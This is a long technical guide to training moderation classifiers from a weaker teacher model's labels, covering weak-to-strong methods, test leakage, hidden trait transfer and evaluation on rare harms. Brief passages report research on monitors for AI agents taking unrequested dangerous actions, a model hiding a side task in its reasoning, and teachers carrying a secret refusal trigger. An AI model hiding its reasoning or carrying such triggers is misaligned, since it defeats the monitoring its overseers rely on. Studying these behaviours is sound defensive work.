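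If it catches only 30%, the chance is still about 0.63. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, and its predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's reliability. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 with small models but added only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4. In that case, the larger model's initial predictions came from a single forced choice and were too weak to correct many labels.

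*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lets the student replace labels only where it is likely to be right. The student first learns, from another dataset with true answers, to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. If that probability is above 0.8, its own answer becomes the label. Otherwise the method keeps the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar texts. The student had 14 billion parameters, and the teacher was either GPT-2 or a model with 1.8 billion. The PGRs, in per cent, on three question-answering tasks were:

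| Method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, 1.8B | BoolQ, 1.8B | CosmosQA, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Reverse KL | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 |
| Selective labels | 65 | 15 | 35 | 71 | 41 | 45 |

The confidence loss helped on SciQ and hurt on BoolQ, but the same GPT-2 teacher was about 65% accurate on both, so the teacher's accuracy can't explain the difference. Plain training had already worked well on SciQ and hardly at all on BoolQ, so the loss may have strengthened whatever the student was learning.

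Reverse KL beat plain training in every column, though its largest gain, 16 points of PGR on BoolQ, was only 1.8 points of accuracy. Selective labelling did best throughout, but it also used true labels from another task. A moderation team could take those from a public safety dataset, but the student might then learn when it can recognise harm in general rather than when it can apply one platform's rules.

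### A replication with smaller models

EleutherAI tested several of these remedies with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, about the sizes a moderation team might use. Plain training worked on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but none of the remedies improved on it consistently:

- The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. The average gain was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.135).
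- Two other changes to the loss were not convincingly better than cross-entropy. One penalised uncertainty, and the other trained only on texts about which the student was unsure.
- For relabelling, the student labelled its own training set and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. After two rounds there was no consistent gain.
- For filtering, a simple classifier on the student's internal activations found the 10% of texts whose weak labels looked least plausible. Dropping them generally did worse than keeping them.

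EleutherAI concludes that plain training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. It also notes that larger models could behave differently, since Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss helped little at similar sizes but a lot when the gap between teacher and student was much bigger.

Burns and colleagues also found that many methods did not help in preliminary tests, including stronger regularisation, a loss designed for noisy labels, averaging the weights during training, and requiring the model to give the same answer to paraphrases. They did not tune these methods thoroughly, but a team with a limited budget has little reason to start with them.

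### Learning from its own reasoning

A larger model may be able to do without the small teacher altogether. Martin and Roger found that their models classified text better when they reasoned before answering than when they answered with one token. They used this difference to train a model without any true labels:

1. The model reasons about each text and gives a verdict.
2. It then trains to give the same verdict in one token, without reasoning.
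3. The trained model labels the texts again, with reasoning, and the cycle repeats.

The second step also improves the model's verdicts after reasoning, which is why repeating the steps can help. In a separate test with true labels, one-token training on cyberattack requests raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model reasoned before giving its verdict. In the self-labelling experiment, performance improved with every cycle, and after five cycles it was close to that of a model trained on true labels.

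This makes self-labelling a strong alternative to using a small teacher. It requires only unlabelled text and the larger model, although reasoning about every text takes far more compute than running a small guard. Martin and Roger were mainly interested in detecting AI agents that take dangerous actions nobody asked for. Such actions may be hidden in a long transcript, where reasoning helps more than it does with a short abusive post.

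Reasoning may help less with ordinary moderation. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* trained a 1.24-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning, and both versions averaged 81.4 F1 on public moderation tests. When a reasoning guard wrote its reasoning again, its verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. These were small models trained to imitate reasoning, so a larger model might still benefit. But if reasoning doesn't improve a model's verdicts, the model can't improve by training on the verdicts it reaches that way.

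### How many good labels would do instead

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* also measured the cost of bad labels. It trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters, on about 127,000 labelled conversations and flipped some of the labels at random:

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.6 |

A classifier trained on a quarter of the data, without added errors, scored 81.4. On these tests, about 32,000 good labels trained a classifier about as well as 127,000 labels with a fifth of them wrong. A small teacher that is 80% accurate would have to label about four times as many texts as a careful human team to match it, even if the teacher's mistakes were random. If they were systematic, extra labels might not make up the difference at all.

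A classifier can also get by with far fewer labels. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, combined a few trusted labels with a large amount of unlabelled text. In the simplest of their methods, the classifier labels an unlabelled text itself. If its confidence is above a threshold $\tau$, that label becomes the training target for a reworded version of the text:

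$$L_{\text{unlabelled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\max q_i > \tau]\;\mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}_i,\, p_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the classifier's prediction for the original text, $\hat{y}_i$ is the label it considers most likely, and $p_i$ is its prediction for the reworded text. CE is cross-entropy, and texts below the threshold contribute nothing. A variant in which three output layers check one another did best on harmful prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset:

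| Trusted labels | F1 with those labels alone | F1 with unlabelled text added |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| 77,013 | 0.870 | – |

Trained on only 2,000 trusted labels, the classifier scored within about four points of its score with 77,000. That left little room for weak labels to improve this model, which has only 180 million parameters. A larger student might make better use of more data.

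Two small language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, contributed to these results by rewording the texts, replacing the harmful phrases with others that had the same intent. With 2,000 labels, using their versions gave an F1 of 0.856, compared with 0.840 for translating the texts into another language and back.

Adding unlabelled text to the 2,000 labels did not help on every test. On OpenAI's moderation data, it lowered F1 from 0.659 to 0.585. All the unlabelled text came from WildGuard, so the classifier may have become more confident about that dataset's style and less accurate on other datasets.

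### An order of work

The simple and cheap steps should come first, because few of the remedies help reliably:

1. Set aside about 500 trusted labels for choosing between versions, and score the teacher and the prompted base on them. If the base is already far more accurate than the teacher, weak labels are likely to make it worse.
2. Fine-tune the base on any other trusted labels. If no student trained on weak labels beats this model, the small teacher is unnecessary.
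3. Train on the weak labels with plain cross-entropy for one epoch, at two or three learning rates, and save a version after every tenth of the data. The student is copying mistakes if its agreement with the teacher keeps rising while its accuracy on the trusted labels falls.
4. Keep the version that does best on the trusted labels. If it barely beats the prompted base, the weak labels have added little.
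5. Try reverse KL, which changes only the loss, and then the confidence loss. A gain that disappears when the run is repeated with another random seed was probably chance. With the confidence loss, a flagging rate that drifts away from the true violation rate means the threshold is wrong.
6. Compare the result with self-labelling. If reasoning does not make the base model's verdicts more accurate on the trusted labels, skip the training cycles.

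## How leakage creates a false gain, and the controls that expose it

Leakage is any route by which information about the test reaches the student, or the people who choose between versions of it, and makes the gain look larger than it is. Suppose a student is no better than its prompted base, and both have a true accuracy of 0.84. If 10% of the test items have leaked into the student's training and it gets 99% of those right, its score will be

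$$0.9 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.855$$

The training appears to have added 1.5 points. Real gains can be nearly as small. For example, safety training raised the F1 score of one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models by 2.5 points.

The false gain is the leaked share of the test multiplied by the extra accuracy on the leaked items. In this example, a tenth of the test leaked, and perfect answers would raise accuracy on those items by 16 points, so the false gain is at most 0.1 × 0.16, or 1.6 points. A leak of that size can't fully explain a five-point gain by the student over its base.

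### Test items in the training text

Publicly available safety datasets contain material from one another, so training data often contain test items. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a collection of safety training text with three sets of harmful prompts. The collection contained 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from XSTest. The study therefore excluded the overlapping BeaverTails prompts from its results.

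If the student trains only on weak labels, a leaked test post comes with the teacher's label, which may be wrong. Suppose 10% of the test posts leaked, the teacher labelled 80% of those correctly, and the student memorised its labels. The student's score is then 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.836, slightly below its true accuracy of 0.84. A leaked post produces a false gain mainly when the correct label leaks too, either because the training mix includes trusted data or because the teacher trained on that post.

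The usual check is to search the training data for short runs of words from each test item. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) ran this search for a 0.6-billion-parameter guard trained on Russian and English, and also planted test items in the data to confirm that the search would find them. The search found 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts and at least 27.1% of a Russian test of prompt injections, which are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions.

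On Aegis, the overlap seems to have had little effect on the guard's score. Removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The strictest rule removed a fifth of the prompts and lowered F1 to 0.809, but that may be because the remaining prompts are harder. The Russian test can't be checked this way because the guard missed only 4 of its 4,417 attacks, so recall stays near 0.999 no matter which prompts are removed. Oblakov and colleagues say this figure should not count as an independent estimate of performance on new attacks.

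Duplicates can matter far more on other tasks. In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found duplicate posts in 18 of 20 social media datasets. When they removed training posts that were nearly identical to test posts and retrained, F1 fell from 62.6 to 43.0 on Twitter'16, a small dataset of rumours. On five offensive-language datasets, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.0. The large fall on Twitter'16 is probably because many people repeat the same rumour, and the copies usually have the same label. The size of an overlap is therefore a poor guide to its effect, so measuring the effect requires rescoring or retraining without the overlapping items.

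#### What the search misses

Word matching misses leaked test items whose wording has changed. The English version of the Russian prompt-injection test is a translation of the same attacks, yet the search found an overlap of only 0.07%. *LogitTrace* (2025) points out that rephrased or translated test items can still inflate scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that exact matching also fails to remove distilled samples and synthetic data. A small model trained on a benchmark could easily paraphrase it when asked for new harmful prompts.

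Comparing embeddings, the vectors a language model computes to represent a text's meaning, catches some paraphrases. *ExpGuard* (2026) counts two prompts as overlapping when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.9. By that measure, 18.6% of its dataset overlaps with BeaverTails, because the dataset includes prompts from an older collection that BeaverTails is also related to. The cut-off is arbitrary, and high similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the student benefited. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, makes the second point about its own embedding search, so it also tests a filtered version of the guard, which is not systematically worse.

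A search can also remove too much, because developers pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that share many of the same words. Oblakov and colleagues found that a strict near-match rule deleted too many of their harmless prompts. An earlier rule, based on runs of four characters, had removed more than 90% of the candidate data.

### Splitting by source, date and policy

It is easier to keep related items apart from the start than to find them later, but a random split does not keep them apart. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) found that the roughly 10,000 tweets still retrievable from one widely used set of hateful tweets came from only 1,458 users. With a random split, a classifier could learn to recognise prolific users instead of hate speech. A later dataset capped the number of tweets per user and put all of each user's tweets in either the training set or the test set.

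Synthetic data need the same treatment. A developer should assign each original post to training or testing before any model rewrites, translates or disguises it, and keep every version of it in the same set. The Russian prompt-injection test overlapped with the training data because the developers had trained on the test's source repository and had made disguised versions of some of its prompts.

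Splitting by date tests the student on posts written after its training data. This protects against reposts and also shows how well the student works on new slang. Splitting by policy tests the student on rules that were not in its training data, as Zentropi did for CoPE-B.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts three kinds of overlap between training and test data as contamination: exact copies, items with the same meaning, and items drawn from the same distribution, such as two random halves of one benchmark. By that standard, many published guard results are contaminated. But a held-out random half of a benchmark, once cleared of duplicates, still gives a valid score for that benchmark, though the same score shouldn't be expected on other data.

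### A teacher that has seen the test

Even if a developer keeps every test item out of the student's training data, the answers can leak through a teacher that trained on those items. Guard models often train on public safety datasets, and their developers do not always exclude the test items. For example, Oblakov and colleagues flag an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia guard model whose training data overlap with the Aegis 2.0 test set.

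In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) showed how much test knowledge can leak through a teacher's scores. They trained a tiny language model, the teacher, on the questions and answers of GPQA, a difficult science test with four choices per question. They then had the teacher score the possible answers to separate medical exam questions, and trained a second tiny model, the student, on those scores. The student was never trained directly on GPQA but got 73.94% of it right. A student trained on the medical questions without the teacher got 25.76%, about what guessing would give. Even when training gave the teacher's scores a weight of only 10% and the true medical answers 90%, the student got 48.5% on GPQA.

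In all of these experiments, the student was no larger than its teacher, and the effect was weaker in newer models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model taught by an 8-billion-parameter one reached 31.5%. The effect might be stronger or weaker when a small guard model teaches a larger one.

Text written by the teacher can carry the same information. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers on benchmark questions and then had them write either sequences of numbers or answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on this text. As a control, other students trained on text from a clean teacher, which had not trained on the benchmark. The results for a 0.6-billion-parameter student were:

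| Test and training text | Change with clean teacher | Change with benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, number sequences | +2.0 | +3.5 |
| GPQA, answers to unrelated questions | 0.0 | +5.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, number sequences | −2.6 | +6.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, answers to unrelated questions | −0.8 | +7.3 |

More than half of the 3.5 points in the first row also appears with the clean teacher, which never saw the questions. Without that comparison, one would attribute all 3.5 points to the benchmark. The remaining 1.5 points amount to three of GPQA's 198 questions, and most of the results come from a single training run. The ARC-Challenge differences are more convincing, but the teacher there had trained only on the training questions. Its students gained legitimate knowledge of the task, and the result mainly shows that text can transmit knowledge it does not appear to contain.

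The best check is therefore a second run with a copy of the teacher trained without the benchmark data. This is often impossible because many guard developers do not publish their training data. A fallback is to score the teacher on both the benchmark and fresh posts of the same kind. A large drop on the fresh posts suggests that the teacher's training data included the benchmark. A test written after the teacher's release avoids the problem.

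### A benchmark in the base model's pretraining

According to *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's paper, public prompt-injection datasets almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of every modern detector built on a large language model. Here, "pretraining leakage" means only that the test data appeared in the model's pretraining data. Burns and colleagues use the term more broadly, for all the human judgement that a model absorbs in pretraining.

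The student and its prompted base share their pretraining, so the leak raises both scores, but not always equally. Pretraining may have exposed the base to the labels without linking them to the instruction, and fine-tuning may then create that link. If the base benefits from memorized labels on 5% of the test and the student on 10%, then with the accuracies in the first example the student shows a false gain of 0.75 points. The leak can also understate the gain from training, because a base that has already memorized many of the answers has fewer errors for training to correct. The comparison between student and teacher is even less reliable, since the two models may have had quite different pretraining data.

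*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts, which it describes as a possible sign of contamination. New prompts may also just be harder, so it is better to run both the student and the base on them and check whether the gap between the two models is the same as on the old benchmark. If the student leads by three points on the benchmark but has no lead on the new prompts, it probably hasn't improved in general.

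*HateModerate* (2023), for example, which tests hate speech detectors against a written policy, prevents leakage by using only newly created data in its test portion, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. This protection doesn't hold for later models that train on the published test.

### Choices made with the test labels

Every time a developer uses the test set to choose a checkpoint, prompt or threshold, a little information about the test set influences the choice. This inflates the chosen option's score by an amount that depends on how many options there are and how much their scores differ by chance. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of the student, all equally good, and any two of them disagree on 8% of posts. On a test of 500 posts, the highest-scoring version will score about 1.4 points above its true accuracy on average. On 2,000 posts, the gap is about 0.7 points.

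Martin and Roger chose their learning rate by performance on one of their test sets. The untrained base model has no learning rate to tune, so this choice can only favour the trained models. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout. Their held-out results are better evidence than their results on the tasks they used for tuning.

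Oblakov and colleagues used three test sets to decide which versions of their guard to keep, and did not record how many times they did so. They scored a fourth, reserved set only once, after the model was final. On that set the guard wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two of the first three sets. They do not attribute the whole difference to selection. The safe replies in the reserved set are unusual because they continue role-play from attempts to trick a chatbot. But the team would not have found the problem using only the sets they had tuned on.

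The team can avoid this by making all choices, for both the prompted base and the student, on a separate validation set and scoring the final test only once. If the team changes the student after seeing the test result, it has used the test as a validation set.

### Test labels from the teacher or a relative

Sometimes the test labels come from the teacher, or from a model that makes similar mistakes. The student then gets credit for copying those mistakes.

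The student in the earlier table was 86.6% accurate and agreed with its teacher on 88.6% of posts. Suppose the prompted base is 86.0% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's, which is right 80% of the time. The base will agree with the teacher on

$$0.86 \times 0.80 + 0.14 \times 0.20 = 0.716$$

of the posts. If the teacher supplies the test labels, the student appears to lead the base by 17 points, when its real lead is 0.6. Even if people label 90% of the test and the teacher only 10%, the apparent lead is 2.2 points. In practice the base and the teacher will share some mistakes, which reduces the effect.

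Having people relabel the whole test set is expensive, but only the posts on which the student and the base disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 150 of 2,000 posts, reviewers need to label only those 150. The reviewers shouldn't know which model gave which answer.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated data, and called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes began to prefer cats too. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

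The original work included a theoretical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step towards the teacher's output, on any data, also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects. Tests on models with different starting weights were negative, so shared weights seemed to be necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that they are not. They varied what the teacher and student had in common, and counted the runs in which the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose above that of every control student:

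| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models had 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. Still, transfer clearly occurs between different models, though it is much stronger within one model.

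The teacher's preference changes how often it writes particular numbers, and this accounts for part of the effect. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% remained in the OLMo models.

A small teacher can influence a larger student. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model's preference for bears transferred to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters. In a related test with a 410-million-parameter student, removing animal names from the training loss eliminated almost all of the transfer. Much of what that student learned was that the teacher gave animal names a higher probability.

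Some traits transfer much less easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, no more than untrained models did. Students trained to match the teachers' token probabilities refused 20% on average and 85.5% at most. Ordinary text contains little information about a rule that applies only in rare cases, while the probabilities contain more.

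None of these experiments used safe-or-unsafe labels from a guard model. When a guard model supplies the labels, the student learns its systematic errors directly from the wrong labels, so hidden transfer would add little. Hidden transfer matters more when a small model generates the text and people label it, because the developer might assume that correct labels have removed all of the small model's influence.

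The practical check is to repeat the run with a teacher from another model family. Judging by the table, this should weaken the hidden transfer considerably, though some could remain. Avoiding LoRA is not a reliable alternative. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights.

### Gains with other causes

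A student can improve on a clean test for reasons that have little to do with its teacher's labels. Such a gain is real and might be useful to a company, but the company could probably get it without the teacher.

Martin and Roger trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested them on biology questions accompanied by a model's written reasoning. In some of these, the model was also working on a maths problem and trying to hide it, which the classifier had to detect. Training on film reviews improved detection by a surprising amount.

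Better calibration partly explains the gain. Before training, the model's scores on this task were badly out of balance, and afterwards they were much better centred. But centring alone does not change how well the scores rank the examples, which is what Martin and Roger measured. Answering thousands of yes-or-no questions must also have made the model better at classifying text in general.

A gain can also come from learning the answer format. Oblakov and colleagues gave their untrained base model a simple Russian prompt that asked for the verdict as structured data. The model often failed to produce a valid answer, and it missed 77% of the harmful items. A fine-tuned guard would beat that score just by learning the answer format. Changing the format after training tests for this. When Martin and Roger replaced "1" and "0" with "yes" and "no", or reworded the instruction, their trained model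 did just as well, so it had learned more than the format.

Even a teacher model's written explanations may help a student model for the wrong reason. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) cites an experiment in which students still improved when trained on shuffled versions of a teacher's reasoning. Exposure to the texts themselves could also contribute to the gain. Training on 100,000 posts from a gaming platform exposes a model to much of the platform's slang, regardless of how the posts are labeled.

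### The control runs

To find out how much the teacher's labels contributed, a developer needs several runs that differ in one ingredient at a time. The accuracies below are invented, for a clean test of 2,000 posts:

| Run | Accuracy | Subtract | Difference in points | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted base | 84.0% | – | – | – |
| Unrelated classification data of equal size | 84.6% | Prompted base | +0.6 | Answer format, calibration and practice at classifying |
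| The base's own labels on the same texts | 85.0% | Unrelated data | +0.4 | Exposure to the texts, and averaging out the base's scattered mistakes |
| Weak labels | 86.5% | The base's own labels | +1.5 | What the teacher's labels add to the base's own |
| Shuffled weak labels | 81.2% | Prompted base | −2.8 | Whether the texts and the share of "unsafe" labels help without correct pairing |
| Weak labels from another model family | 86.1% | Weak labels | −0.4 | How far the result depends on this teacher, including hidden transfer |
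| Trusted labels | 90.0% | Weak labels | +3.5 | The cost of the teacher's mistakes |

The student beats its prompted base by 2.5 points, but only 1.5 of them depend on the small teacher model. The other point comes from training the larger model on its own labels. If that run had also reached 86.5%, the teacher would have contributed nothing to the gain, even if the student scored well above it.

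The base should generate its own labels using the same prompt as in the prompted-base test, without extra reasoning. If it reasons first, the run becomes the self-labelling method described earlier and no longer shows what the texts alone contribute.

The unrelated data should be quite far from what the policy covers. Martin and Roger found that training their model on cyberattack requests improved its detection of dangerous AI agents 75% as much as training it on agent transcripts did. A control that used data from a similar kind of harm would therefore produce much of the effect it is meant to exclude.

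The gap of 5.3 points between weak and shuffled labels exaggerates the teacher's contribution, because long training on shuffled labels destroys the base model's ability to distinguish safe posts from unsafe ones. If 20% of the labels are "unsafe" and they no longer match the posts, the model minimizes its loss by giving every post a score of 0.2. The shuffled run is mainly useful for detecting leakage and other false gains, since any improvement over the base must come from something other than the labels.

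The teacher from another family should be about as accurate as the original teacher on trusted labels. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of a shared origin with the effect of better or worse labels. The 0.4-point difference in the table amounts to eight posts, which is too few to show anything.

If the small model also writes the training texts, the developer should have the same labellers, preferably human, label both those texts and an equal number of collected posts. Comparing students trained on each set shows the effect of using generated texts instead of collected ones.

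All the runs need the same number of examples and training steps, and the same effort in choosing learning rates and thresholds. Even then, some leaks won't show up in the table. A benchmark in the pretraining data affects every row. A teacher trained on the test data will raise the weak-label score, and the whole rise will look like a benefit of the teacher's labels. So the developer has to rule out these leaks separately.

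### Is the difference larger than chance?

The 1.5-point difference between weak labels and the base's own labels is 30 posts out of 2,000. Both models judged the same posts and gave the same answer on most of them, so only the posts where they disagreed are useful for comparing their accuracy. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate tests would ignore this overlap and put the difference at about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

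A paired test looks only at the others. Suppose that the student trained on weak labels corrects 90 of the control's mistakes and gets 60 posts wrong that the control got right. If the two models were equally good, each of these 150 posts would be equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{90 - 60}{\sqrt{90 + 60}} \approx 2.4$$

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. F1 and AUROC have no formula this simple, so a developer can use a paired bootstrap for them, as Martin and Roger did for some of their comparisons. The developer draws a new test set at random from the original, with repeats allowed, scores both models on it, and does this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies.

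Both methods assume that the posts are independent. If the 2,000 posts are 250 prompts in eight disguised versions each, and the models treat all versions of a prompt alike, then z falls from 2.4 to about 0.9. In that case, the bootstrap should draw whole groups of versions instead of single posts. Testing many categories separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With seven independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 30%.

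A paired test also doesn't measure variation between training runs. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard with three random seeds and got an average F1 of 0.844 ± 0.011 on disguised prompts, while the released version scored 0.852. If accuracy has a similar standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point gain. Training each of the two setups with six seeds would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.6 points, making a 1.5-point gain distinguishable from seed variation.

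## Testing on rare harms, unfamiliar text and changed policies

A student can become more accurate overall while getting worse at detecting one kind of harm. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 posts in a test set violate the policy, and that only 20 of those encourage self-harm, all through euphemisms. The teacher has a systematic error on such posts, while the prompted base recognises many of them from its pretraining. The table counts the posts that each model classifies correctly:

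| Posts | Total | Teacher | Prompted base | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 600 | 480 | 492 | 540 |
| Hate speech | 380 | 304 | 304 | 342 |
| Self-harm | 20 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Permitted | 9,000 | 8,550 | 8,640 | 8,730 |
| Overall accuracy | | 93.4% | 94.5% | 96.2% |

The student is 1.7 points more accurate than its prompted base and catches 89% of all violations, compared with the base's 81%. But its recall on self-harm is only 30%, compared with the base's 70%. Missing these eight additional posts lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Comparing the student only with its teacher would also hide the loss, because the teacher catches even fewer self-harm posts. Averaging recall over the three harms with equal weight does show the loss, with the average falling from 77% for the base to 70% for the student.

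Twenty posts are enough to notice a drop this large, but they give only a rough estimate of recall. If the student catches 6 of 20, its true recall could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. If it catches 60 of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. A random sample would need about 100,000 posts to contain 200 of this kind, so testers have to search for them, for example in user reports. Searching only among the posts that the teacher flagged would leave out the ones it missed.

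The loss may also grow during training, because students tend to copy more of their teacher's mistakes the longer they train. Scoring every saved checkpoint by category would show whether recall on a rare harm is falling while overall accuracy rises.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Suppose that each day a service handles ten million messages, 10,000 of which violate its policy, and its reviewers can check 20,000 flagged messages. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 500,000 messages. With a rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 10,000, which the reviewers can manage. If its recall is 0.90 at the 5% rate and 0.30 at the 0.1% rate, the service would have to use the lower rate and would catch 3,000 violations a day rather than 9,000.

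Ordinary AUROC says little about this, because false-positive rates below 0.1 make up only a tenth of the curve's horizontal axis. Recall at one chosen rate is more relevant, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study of cheap monitors at Anthropic, found it too noisy. They put the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measure the area between 0.001 and 0.1. If $R(f)$ is the recall at false-positive rate $f$, then

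$$\text{log-scaled AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} R(10^{u})\,du$$

The range covers two powers of ten, so dividing by 2 keeps the result between 0 and 1. False-positive rates from 0.001 to 0.01 now count as much as those from 0.01 to 0.1. This can reverse the order of two classifiers, as in this invented example:

| False-positive rate | Recall of classifier A | Recall of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
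| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary AUROC | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Log-scaled AUROC | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Classifier B has the higher AUROC only because it has better recall at false-positive rates too high for any busy service to accept. Random scores get an AUROC of 0.5 but only about 0.02 on this measure.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of permitted text. At a rate of 0.001, a test with 2,000 permitted posts produces two false alarms on average, and one with 20,000 produces twenty. Ordinary traffic is a cheap source of posts, but it contains some real violations. A good classifier will flag many of those, so people need to check the flagged posts before counting them as false alarms.

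Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that results on validation data can understate a larger model's performance. They retrained only the last layer of their largest model to detect attempts to get dangerous biological information. It did about as well on requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and on real attacks as a separate classifier that takes a quarter as much compute to run as the large model. Yet its loss on validation data was much higher than that of fully trained models that did equally well on those tests. They attribute this to larger models generalising better to text unlike their training data. A larger student could have the same advantage over its teacher, and a test on familiar text would not show it.

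### Guard models on a platform's own posts

Specialised training does not always carry over to a new platform. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, including 1,000 random ones. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe. They tested two guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Mistral's Shieldstral, and the general models behind them, on both text and images:

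| Model and policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Its base, Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Its Mistral base, Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

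Fewer than 30 of the random posts were unsafe, so the recall figures are rough. But on a set of posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of them unsafe, Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's policy still had a recall of only 0.61, compared with 0.96 for Scout. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down model with 12 billion parameters and Scout is much larger.

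The difference in size hardly matters when choosing a teacher. If Llama Guard 4 labelled random Bluesky posts using its own categories, about 91% of its "unsafe" labels would be wrong. Scout could label the same posts more accurately from the written policy alone, so training it on Llama Guard 4's labels would probably make it worse.

Wu, Lu and Mou (2026), in *CARO*, report a similar result for posts from Chinese platforms, with F1 scores for each category:

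| Model | Politics | Gambling | Bias | Violence | Pornography | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 12.0 | 29.4 | 45.7 | 41.8 | 74.1 | 35.6 | 39.7 |
| General Llama 3 (8B) | 58.5 | 90.6 | 65.2 | 81.0 | 55.9 | 44.2 | 67.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning on platform data | 82.8 | 98.6 | 70.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 63.7 | 84.2 |

Llama Guard 3 beats the general model only on pornography, which most content policies cover. It does worst on politics, where the rules depend heavily on the country and platform. The language of the posts may also explain part of the gap. Plain fine-tuning on the platform's own labelled data gave much better results than either model, so the task was learnable.

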